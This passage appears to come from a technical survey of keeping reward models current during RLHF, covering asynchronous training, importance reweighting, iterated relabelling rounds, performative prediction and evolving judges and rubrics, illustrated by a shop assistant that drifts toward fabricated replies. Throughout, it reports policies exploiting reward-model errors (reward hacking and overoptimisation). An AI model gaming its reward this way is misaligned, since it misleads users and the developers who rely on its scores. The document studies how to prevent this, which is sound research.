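With two ratios, a limit of 8 lowered scores on these tests by at most a point. In the main comparison, asynchronous training at that limit cut the time from 41.0 hours to 14.8 and scored 42.2 on AIME. The very low scores for ordinary PPO at a limit of 4 probably come from a run that went badly, since each setting had only one run and a limit of 4 should do less harm than a limit of 8. The table is good evidence that using two ratios helps, but it gives only weak evidence of exactly how old the data can get before training suffers.

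No single age is safe for all settings, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters as much. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes training two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The machines that wrote responses received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. In the main tests, training stayed stable when this interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore meant halving the learning rate to keep training stable. The product roughly measures how far the model can move before those machines receive new weights, so the result fits the earlier distinction between lag and drift.

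Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect when they collapsed. Collapse came after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷. A short trial can make an unsafe setting look safe, because some of these runs improved first, and close to the boundary, gradient alignment, which the researchers tracked as a warning sign, rose only around the time of the collapse. Most settings had only one run, and the recorded collapse times are coarse because they fall on the points when the copies received new weights. The tests also used GRPO without additional correction for old responses, so the boundary may be further out for a method like AReaL's.

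A developer can also lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. Huang and colleagues do this in *Stable Asynchrony* and report stable training on responses as much as 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a method, designed for old responses, that equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding with fewer samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) instead uses only on-policy responses, while still overlapping generating responses with training.

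Most of these experiments scored answers automatically, so their rewards could not go out of date. When the rewards come from a reward model fitted to old labels, a correct ratio only makes training follow that model's scores more closely, including its mistakes. Reusing responses can make this problem worse by moving the trained model further from where it started. When Noukhovitch and colleagues made two or three updates from each batch, their smaller models reached a higher win rate for the same number of responses, but models of every size had to move further from the starting model to reach a given win rate.

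### Reweighting the labels behind a reward model

Ackermann and colleagues apply the importance weight to the judge. As explained earlier, a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly settles on a compromise that suits the old policy's responses. They try to find the compromise that suits the current policy, using the same labels but weighting each pair by the product of its two responses' importance weights. The label itself does not enter the weight, because they assume that people would judge the same two responses in the same way as before. Refitting after every update would take too long, so they work in rounds:

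1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs in the ordinary way.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 responses.
3. Calculate every pair's weight under the new policy and refit the reward model to the weighted pairs.
4. Reset the parts of the training algorithm that had adapted to the old reward model.
5. Train again, now with the KL penalty measured from the policy at the end of the previous round.

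With unlimited March pairs, full weights would change the reward model from +0.73 points per level of detail to about −0.70, the value that fits May replies. Training would at first discourage fabrication, as the shop needs, but it would also discourage the padded replies that staff like. Three of the simplified training rounds used earlier would turn the May mixture into about 85% plain, 14% padded and 1% fabricated replies. Refitting to that mixture gives +0.46, so training would begin to reward fabrication again. Reweighting therefore gives a better compromise only for the current mixture of replies. The average true score would have risen from −0.20 to 0.11, well short of the 0.41 that the shop could have had by stopping early.

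Real weights also vary enormously, as in the shop example, where 10,000 pairs shrank to an effective 107. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for their method that grows in proportion to the largest weight. For whole responses, that weight can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

The new method nonetheless performed well. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and three rounds of the new method won 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the comparisons. In single runs with larger models, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% in one case and from 64.9% to 79.8% in another. On a chatbot task the gains were only about three points. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, the win rate was 57.0% for ordinary PPO and 70.4% for the new method.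 The new method took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

### What the ablation leaves of the explanation

The method changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately, with one run each:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6 |
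| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points. The full method gained 9.0 points in two rounds and 12.1 in three, so the reweighted reward model accounts for at most 1.1 points of the two-round gain and 4.2 points of the three-round gain.

Even this remainder may have little to do with the weights. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely then counts only about 1.4% more. In the main language-model experiments, they also compared the current policy with a mixture of nine parts original policy and one part current policy. This caps the ratio at 10, and 10^0.001 is about 1.002, so no pair's weight could rise by more than about 0.2%. Weights could fall somewhat further, but a pair whose probability had fallen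 by a factor of 10^43 would still keep about 90% of its weight. With such weights, the shop's refitted reward model would still give +0.73 points per level of detail.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that, for responses of 106 tokens, using this exponent is close to averaging the ratio over the tokens. But averaging would require an exponent of about 1/106, or 0.009, so the weights they used are much flatter than averaging would produce.

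Two further results fit poorly with the reweighting explanation. The first is that stronger weights brought no consistent benefit. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the exponent, the win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. The dip at 0.003 suggests that runs can differ by several points through chance alone. The researchers did not test an exponent of 0, which would have refitted the reward model without weights and kept everything else the same. That test could show whether a second reward model helps simply because its errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit. The second result is that less frequent refitting worked better, although according to the theory refitting should be as frequent as possible. Ackermann and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because each reset makes the next updates inaccurate for a while.

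They did use full weights in one small experiment, in which the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model was a tiny network. The refitted reward models became more accurate around the current policy, and training came close to the best result in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled. So reweighting can work when the ratios are manageable, though the language-model experiments hardly test it.

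They do support moving the KL reference in stages, which ProRL also does under the name "reference resets". But the justification for moving it was that the reweighted reward model would be accurate near the current policy. If the weights barely change the reward model, moving the reference just allows the policy to drift further from the labelled responses. In the idealised case, two full stages with the same reward model produce exactly the same policy as one stage with half the penalty. For the shop, halving the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the true score from 0.41 to −0.16. The summarisation models evidently had room to improve before further drift became harmful, although tuning the penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method. A developer who moves the reference in this way needs to check the policy's output after each stage.

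### Simpler weights and invented labels

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which Wenxuan Zhou and co-workers proposed in 2024, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses. It does not divide by their original probabilities, so a developer can use it on data from an unknown model. But Ackermann and colleagues show that it corrects for drift only if the original model wrote every response with equal probability. In May, the shop's assistant writes plain and fabricated replies 30% of the time each, so WPO would weight them equally. But their importance weights are 0.43 and 30 respectively, because fabricated replies are so rare in the March data.

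In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, WPO raised DPO's win rate by 1.0 to 3.3 points in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three, so they are too generous in calling this a consistent improvement.

Hao Lang and co-workers (2024) instead create labels for new responses. Their method has the current policy write ten responses to a prompt, and a second model groups the ones that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, the method labels a response from it as better than a response from another group, and the reward model trains on these pairs. The method assumes that the policy's most common answer is usually the better one. That may hold for factual questions, but it fails when training has made a bad habit common. If six of ten May replies promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, the method labels a reply with that promise as the better one.

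Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the method and wrote their own version. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. On the summarisation task with three runs, it averaged 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely. A faithful copy of the original might do better, so this is only moderate evidence against the method.

### Adapting a reward model to unlabelled responses

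Other methods use new responses without giving them labels. MetaRM, from Dou and colleagues, addresses the shrinking differences between scores described earlier. For each step of reward-model training, it works as follows:

1. Take several current responses to the same prompt and temporarily adjust the reward model so that their scores lie further apart.
2. Calculate the loss of this adjusted model on the original labelled pairs.
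3. Use the result to update the unadjusted model.

Labelled pairs get more weight if learning from them would also separate the new responses. The first step uses only the size of the gap between two scores, so the information about which response is better still comes entirely from the old pairs. The shop's reward model would keep favouring fabricated replies, because the labels on the March pairs it can use do not, on balance, count against fabrication.

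Dou and colleagues alternated between this procedure and policy training, using a 7-billion-parameter model. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model 39% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. On summaries, the figure peaked at 78% in the fourth round and fell to 72% in the fifth. Human judges showed the same rise and fall. The policy from the best round won 65% of helpfulness comparisons against a policy trained with ordinary PPO and lost 5%, though choosing the best round favours the method. The gains and the eventual decline both look real. A developer would expect the decline if the adapted reward model still had errors for training to exploit.

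*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a method called DIAL. It trains a reward model on old, labelled responses while also training the model's internal representations so that a second component can't distinguish those responses from new, unlabelled ones. If good new responses end up with representations similar to those of good old ones, what the reward model learned from the old labels also applies to the new responses.

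This works best when the new text has the same content in a different form. With English labels and unlabelled text in Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from about 62% to 66%, matching the accuracy of training on labels in those languages. Transfer from short argument fragments to whole student essays was much less successful. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556, while a reward model trained on essay labels reached 0.855.

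Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL on policy drift. After each pass of PPO training, they adapted the reward model to responses the policy had just written. The task was to answer safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than it did against a frozen reward model and performed better on new prompts. The task has only two outcomes, comply or refuse, and the original labels presumably included both, so the test provides little evidence about entirely new kinds of behaviour.

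The method can also make the two sets of responses look alike without carrying over the right preference. Wu and Choudhury give the example of picking the odd one out. In the labelled data, the odd one out is a vegetable among fruit, so a reward model can do well by learning only to avoid fruit. In the new task, it is a fruit among vegetables. The reward model can align the two sets and still avoid fruit, even though the fruit is now the right answer, and unlabelled data isn't enough to detect the mistake.

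For the shop, perfectly aligning the March and May data would guarantee scoring errors. Fabricated replies make up 1% of the March data and 30% of the May data. If the two sets had identical distributions inside the reward model, at most 1% of May replies could share representations with the March fabrications. The other fabricated May replies would have to share representations with plain or padded March replies, and would receive the same scores as those replies.

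### Ensembles and caution

A developer can also leave the reward model's gaps unfilled and avoid relying on its scores there. One way to do this is with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, for example on different samples of the same pairs. The members tend to disagree where the labels provide little information. Training can then use the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a multiple of their spread, so that a response earns a high score only if the members agree. This is a practical way to obtain the pessimistic reward model discussed earlier.

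If the shop had only 100 labelled pairs, about two would include a fabricated reply. If the reward model also had a separate score for each type of reply, some members of an ensemble might score fabrication high and others low, and training on the lowest score would discourage it. With 10,000 pairs and a reward model that uses only the level of detail, every member would give between about 0.67 and 0.79 points per level, so even the member that gives the fewest points would rank fabricated replies first.

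Ackermann and colleagues cite three papers from 2024 that found better alignment with ensembles. The title of one, by Jacob Eisenstein and co-workers, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Members that share training data and a design will share many errors, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. A cautious ensemble may also give a low score to a new kind of reply that people would have liked.

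### What no correction can supply

Imagine two shops with identical March pairs, none of which includes a promise to refund a late parcel. Staff at one shop, where the owner would honour such a promise, would prefer replies that make it, while staff at the other would reject those replies. In May, the AI assistants at both shops start making the promise equally often.

Reweighting, invented labels, adaptation to new responses and ensembles all use the March labels, the models' probabilities and the unlabelled May replies. These are the same at both shops, so any of the methods would score the promise identically at both and be wrong at one. An ensemble might discourage the promise at both shops, which is the less damaging error, but the first shop's assistant would still be worse than it could be.

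Importance weights fail here because they can only change how much existing examples count, so they can't make up for missing ones.

A reward model may still score the promise correctly, because the language model it is built on was already trained on a lot of text about customers, shops and broken promises. But that knowledge would be the same at both shops, so only someone who knows whether the owner will pay the refund can say which score is right.

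## Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model

To find out whether a refund promise is a good reply, each of the two shops has to collect new labels from its staff on replies that contain one. A reward model retrained on those labels can then base its scores for these replies on evidence. But training against the new reward model changes the replies again, so developers usually repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF as ongoing work in which developers repeatedly update the preference data, the reward models and even the test prompts.

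### One round and its choices

A round has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy, and perhaps from other checkpoints too.
2. Have people label the pairs, and keep some back for testing.
3. Fit a reward model to the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train a policy against it, starting from either the original model or the latest policy.
5. Compare the new policy with the previous one, then stop or go back to step 1.

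Sampling only from the latest policy gives the most relevant pairs, but it can leave out contrasts the reward model needs to learn. If an assistant now apologises in every reply, for example, its replies need to be compared with March replies that don't apologise. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises standard sampling for depending on the policy's own randomness to produce anything new. Some methods therefore encourage the policy to try responses for which the reward model's scores are uncertain.

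Old labels are still correct if the rules and people's preferences haven't changed, so the main drawback of keeping them is the extra computing time. Restarting the policy instead of continuing from the last round discards what it learned in that round, including any unwanted behavior.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential use of this procedure. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They first made 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. They made another 52,000 on responses that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16. Over about five weeks, they then made 22,000 on responses from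 policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week. Each time, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

The researchers wanted more labels on high-scoring responses. Their reward models were least reliable on these, which they attributed to a lack of data, and a policy trained to maximise the score produces such responses. They also worried that reinforcement learning would make the responses too alike, so they gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. This also let them compare the snapshots as the labels came in.

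The final policies had more data and better training settings than the earlier ones, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison of two policies. One used a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, about 44,000 in all. The other used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, split evenly among the three sources, with about 15,000 from each. The settings were the same for both. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

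The advantage therefore didn't come from having more labels. It is harder to say how much of it came from labelling trained policies, because they supplied only a third of the mix, and another third came from picking the best responses of a model that had not changed. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better during the project, which would have improved the later labels. Even with the new labels, the reward model wasn't fully reliable, since crowdworkers' ratings of the final policies still didn't match its predictions.

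### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choices separately. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million, with some of 160 million for comparison. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could change a lot. The researchers ran nearly every design eight times.

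In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. The policy was restarted each round, and by the fourth the gold score stayed positive at similar distances, regardless of how the labels were combined. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but improvement began to flatten after the third.

| Choice | Options | Result |
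|---|---|---|
| Labels | All rounds pooled, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or the latest round only | Pooling was best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats; sampling was slightly better than using the latest round |
| Reward models | The latest, the average or lowest score of all so far, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling the labels |
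| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original model was most robust |

Policies that continued training from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with labels chosen the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues think the long training had made the continued policies' responses too uniform, which leaves little variation for reinforcement learning to use.

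The blend mixes the parameters of two models:

next start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest policy

Setting η = 1 simply continues training, and a lower η undoes part of the last round. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Blending did much better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds it might match or overtake restarting. Restarting also limits how much a policy can gain, because the policy has to make all its progress within one round.

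### How much of the failure was staleness

The runs that used only the latest labels and restarted the policy provide this study's best evidence that stale labels caused much of the trouble. In the first and fourth rounds, these runs had the same number of labels, the same kind of reward model and the same starting policy. They differed mainly in which policy had written the labelled responses, yet only the fourth-round policies avoided the collapse.

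The success of pooling is harder to interpret because much of the gain may come from having more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels, while the alternatives had 1,000, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Wolf and colleagues don't report comparing the pooled model with one fitted to 4,000 labels on the original model's responses, which would have shown whether labels on newer responses also helped. The equal-sized comparison at Anthropic partly answers that question.

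Some overoptimisation remained in every design, probably in part because of staleness too, since each reward model learned from the previous policy's responses and the new policy then moved beyond them. Wolf and colleagues measured the discrepancy between the spread of each reward model's scores and that of the gold model's. In every round, the discrepancy was small while the policy was near the labelled responses and grew as it moved beyond them. This fits the explanation, but the measure doesn't account for which response got which score, so two models could have identical spreads and rank the responses in opposite orders. When the researchers used only the latest labels, the discrepancy in the last round was consistently low, even though the policies were worse than with pooled labels.

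Retraining also can't remove random scoring errors, or let a reward model with 70 million parameters reproduce every preference of a judge a hundred times its size. Results improved with larger reward models, which suggests that size mattered.

The study's ranking of the choices is more reliable than its numbers. The models were tiny by current standards, and few developers would let a policy drift 200 nats. The simulated labeller was also perfectly consistent, whereas human labellers disagree, get tired and change their minds. With noisy labels, pooling might help even more, because it averages out mistakes. But if the rules or people's tastes changed between rounds, pooling could do harm, as the shop's old refund refusals did.

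### What developers do with old labels and old policies

Meta's developers also worked in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, and by the end the developers had collected more than a million comparisons of their own. Before each new round, they collected labels on the latest version's responses so that the reward model would stay accurate for that version. They also kept public comparisons of other models' responses because they found no sign that these did harm.

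The developers had worse results when they discarded old material from the policy's own training. In these rounds, they used the reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, then trained the policy to imitate it. Up to the third version, they used only responses from the version just before, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhymes. They then added the best responses from all earlier versions and report a considerable improvement, though they give no figures. The policy can forget in this way even if nothing is wrong with the reward model, so pooling the labels alone would not prevent it.

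In the six rounds that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, the developers fitted the reward model to all the preference data collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model can apply what it learned from old pairs to new text, whereas DPO trains the policy on the old responses. The two responses in each pair came from different models, some trained on different data, and the developers made the prompts harder as the models improved. They also found early on that their data was too apologetic, and limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". The shop could do the same while it waits for labels that show whether apologies help.

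*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a cheaper procedure for mathematics. The developers kept training the existing reward model on responses from the current policy, mixed with 10% historical data to limit forgetting. They then continued training the same policy, using its current version as the new KL reference. Continuing with the same policy was the riskiest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but mathematical answers can be checked, so a developer would notice sooner if the policy had started to exploit the reward model.

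There is little evidence on the best proportion of old data, but *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) supports using some. Retraining the reward model on a mix of pairs from the start of training and pairs comparing the updated policy with the previous one produced better policies than retraining it on either kind alone. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies a similar compromise to the policy. After each of three rounds of DPO, it blends the current and earlier policies and uses the result as the next reference model.

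Some developers avoid the whole process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 rejected reward models that score single steps of reasoning, partly because such models need a retraining pipeline.

### Why retraining moves its own target

When the shop fits a reward model to May replies and trains the assistant against it, the June assistant writes different replies, so the training itself makes the reward model out of date. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, its interest rates change, and the outcomes change again.

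A model is stable if refitting it to the data that results from its use gives the same model back. Wolf and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF, where a reward model is stable if developers can train a policy against it, label that policy's replies, refit the reward model to those labels, and get the same scores.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

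ε × L / γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. L limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most the factor on the left. If the factor is 0.5, at most about 6% of the distance remains after four rounds, and if it is 0.9, as much as 66% may remain. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining can cycle forever. This can also happen, however small ε is, if the loss has no finite L or no positive γ.

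RLHF generally doesn't meet these conditions, because neural networks don't have losses of the required shape and, as Wolf and colleagues point out, a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reframes the theory in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits networks better. Retraining may still work when the conditions aren't met, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there is no guarantee.

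The shop's simplified reward model, whose only input is a reply's level of detail, can cycle over repeated rounds of retraining. Suppose in every round the shop has unlimited labels, restarts from the March assistant and uses a KL penalty of 0.5.

| Round | Latest labels only: points per level | True average score | All labels pooled: points per level | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.73 | 0.41 | +0.73 | 0.41 |
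| 2 | 0.00 | 0.27 | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | +0.73 | 0.41 | +0.36 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.27 | +0.39 | 0.39 |

The first reward model rewards detail, so fabricated replies rise to nearly 9%. Labels on the new replies penalise fabrication so heavily that the refitted model doesn't reward detail. Training the March assistant with this model leaves it unchanged, so its replies contain hardly any fabrication and the next reward model rewards detail again. A shop that used only its latest labels would repeat this cycle every two rounds.

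Pooling the labels ends the cycle, and the reward model settles at about +0.41. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves a similar general result, that reusing data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a wider range of problems and can speed it up. A stronger KL penalty also helps, because the replies then change less when the reward model changes. With a penalty of 1, the reward model settles at +0.54 even when it is trained on only the latest labels.

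Restarting also brings RLHF closer to the theory, which assumes that the same model always produces the same data. If the developer instead continues from the latest policy, the replies depend on every reward model used so far.

But a stable reward model need not be a good one. The pooled version settles at a true score of 0.39, slightly below the 0.41 that the shop had after one round, because this reward model can't detect fabrication however much the shop relabels. Retraining does protect the shop from a badly chosen penalty. With a penalty of 0.25, training against the frozen March reward model lowers the true score to −0.16, whereas pooled retraining eventually settles at about 0.41. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in the general problem, even when retraining reliably converges, the stable point can be the worst possible model by the original objective.

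Gauthier and colleagues try to correct for the loop itself. Their method uses the change in each candidate response's score after the last retraining. If the score fell, the reward model had probably been overrating that response, so the method lowers the score further when selecting responses for training. They tested a version of this on a policy with 1 billion parameters, retraining only the last layer of the reward model. Another language model compared the two policies' answers to 817 questions and rated the corrected policy's answer better in 242 cases and the ordinary policy's better in 201, with 374 ties. When the method had access to the simulated labeller's actual preferences, the count was 440 to 256. The idea looks sound, but the gain was small without that information.

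### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose the shop has $7,100, a label costs $0.67, and each round costs another $400 in computing and staff time. It can buy 10,000 labels in one round, or about 8,200 spread over four rounds of 2,050.

In March, one in 100,000 of the assistant's replies promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer. The single large batch contains 20,000 replies, and there is an 82% chance that none of them includes such a promise. The reward model would then score these promises without having been trained on any. Suppose it scores them 4 points above all other replies, which it scores equally. With a penalty of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a promise by e^8, or about 3,000, so 2.9% of replies now contain one, and the shop has no labels left to detect the increase.

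With four rounds, the first reward model may make the same mistake, but the second batch contains about 119 replies with a promise. Staff reject them, and the new reward model learns to score such replies, say, 2 points below the rest. If the shop restarts from the March assistant, the promise appears in about one reply in 5 million. If it continues from the latest policy and makes that policy the KL reference, the promise still appears in one reply in 1,800, more than 50 times as often as in March.

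The 119 rejected replies are still useful after the restart. The third batch will almost certainly contain no promises, so a reward model fitted only to that batch would again have to score promises without having been trained on any.

The extra rounds make the reward model somewhat less precise on ordinary replies. With 8,200 labels instead of 10,000, the final reward model's standard errors are about 10% larger. In the first round, with only 2,050 labels, they are more than twice as large. A better plan would be to collect 4,000 labels in the first round and 1,400 in each of the other three. The second batch would still contain about 80 promises.

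One large round makes more sense if the shop plans only a slight correction, or if each round is expensive. At $2,000 a round, four rounds would exceed the budget before anyone labelled a pair. Extra rounds are also poor value when the reward model can't represent what staff object to. The shop would then do better to spend the money on a reward model that can, for example one that can look up delivery dates.

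To decide when to stop, the shop can include in each new batch some pairs that compare a reply from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. These labels help fit the next reward model and also show whether the last round was worthwhile. With 400 such pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the shop would probably notice a 57% preference among staff for the new replies but could easily miss a 52% preference. If the new policy loses, the shop should go back to the earlier one and keep the labels. If the two are level, another round on the same kinds of messages will probably bring little improvement, though harder messages might still reveal a difference. Llama 3's developers changed their prompts between rounds to look for weaknesses in the model.

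## Updating the judge or rubric during training

Human relabelling leaves the reward model unchanged between rounds. A language model can judge responses far more quickly than people can, so some developers use one to replace or revise the stored judgment during training. These judgments are recent but may still be wrong, and in some of these methods the policy's own output helps set the standard for its responses.

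### Scoring each response directly

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) described the reward model as going stale and tested a method that doesn't use one. In this method, direct scoring, a language model prompted to act as a judge rates every new response from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the average is 7.1, or about 0.36 after rescaling to a range from −1 to 1.

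"RLAIF vs. RLHF: Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback" compared two ways of using the same small judge to train a summarization policy. In the first, the judge labelled pairs of summaries in advance, and a reward model learned from the labels. In the second, the judge scored the policy's summaries directly during training. People preferred the first policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, and the second's 74% of the time. When they compared the two policies with each other, they chose the directly scored one 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, where the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, the directly scored policy won 66% of comparisons with the starting model.

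Lee and colleagues suggest that the advantage arises because a fitted reward model loses some of the labeller's judgment and also goes stale. Their experiment can't separate these two effects. A developer could separate them by having the labeller judge pairs of responses generated at the start of training and pairs generated at the end, then checking whether the reward model agrees with the labeller less often on the later pairs.

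Direct scoring solves only part of the staleness problem. Nobody fitted this judge to the policy's early responses, so it has no compromise that suits March replies and fails on May ones. But the judge is still fixed, and training can exploit its errors. If the shop's judge can't look up delivery dates, it may reward invented ones even when its scores are fresh. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking in policies trained with judges that don't reason before scoring.

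Direct scoring also requires running the judge on every response. To save computing, Lee and colleagues used their smallest and least accurate labeller.

A fixed judge doesn't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it before training, so that about 70% of the answers it rated at 70% should be right. They then trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against a key that the judge never saw. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, even as the policy's answers changed. A simpler judge built on the same model was 9 to 13 points too low. The run was short and the questions had definite answers, so the result may not carry over to months of training on customer messages. But it is a reason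 to measure a judge's errors on current responses before building a system to keep revising it.

### Training the judge on the policy's responses

A prompted judge has had no practice with the particular policy that it scores. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested whether such practice helps. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and their judge was Qwen3-32B, a much larger model that reasons before it gives a verdict. They trained both on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, such as equations and matrices:

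1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem.
2. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer right or wrong.
3. The researchers selected 18,774 examples, balanced between right and wrong, and used reinforcement learning to reward the judge whenever its verdict matched the label.
4. They then used the judge's verdicts to train the policy on 3,000 problems, without giving the judge any reference answers.

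They trained two more judges the same way, one on answers from a model weaker than the policy and one on answers from a stronger model. The table gives the trained policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Judge | Whose answers it trained on | Policy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | none | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | none | 41.9 |
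| Qwen3-32B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | the policy's own | 43.4 |

Training made all three judges more accurate on the kind of answers they were trained on. But training a judge on another model's answers produced slightly worse policies than leaving it untrained. The judge trained on the policy's own answers did best, and beat the larger model that had supplied its labels.

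Much of the best judge's lead comes from one of the five competitions, HMMT 2024. Without it, the judge's lead over the prompted version of itself falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, and its leads over the other two trained judges fall from 2.3 and 3.0 points to 1.3 each. On a separate set of physics problems, the policy trained with this judge reached 18.8% accuracy, against 16.5% with the prompted version. The study is therefore moderate evidence that a judge should train on the right model's responses, and weaker evidence that training a judge works better than giving it a good prompt.

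Recent examples also didn't help a judge that was no stronger than the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, training it on its own answers lowered the policy's average score from 38.8% to 37.8%.

The judge's examples all came from the starting policy, and the judge then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 steps of policy training. The results therefore support matching the judge to the starting policy, but they don't show whether updating the judge later would help.

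### Rubrics that change with the policy

A judge can score every reply correctly and still stop being useful for training. Suppose the shop's rubric has three criteria: the reply answers the question, apologises and explains how to claim a refund. By May, every reply meets all three. In group-relative training, the model learns only from differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so it now learns nothing, as with a problem that every attempt solves.

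Adding criteria is one way to restore the differences. *DR Tulu* (2025) presents a research assistant, trained with "evolving rubrics", that searches the web and writes answers with citations. *EvoRS* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues, describes the method as taking additional criteria from the current policy's responses and adding them to each task's rubric. For the shop, comparing May replies might produce the criterion "gives a delivery date only if it appears in the tracking record", which wasn't needed in March.

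Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, also decide when a rubric needs changing. In their method, RACE, one model with 8 billion parameters writes both the responses and the rubrics, and a frozen judge with 1.7 billion applies them. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and RACE sorts the groups by their scores:

- If the scores differ enough, the group is informative and the policy trains on it.
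- If the scores are nearly equal and so are the responses, the group has collapsed. No rubric could say much about it, so RACE skips it.
- If the scores are nearly equal but the responses differ, the rubric has failed. RACE leaves the group out of policy training and stores its highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

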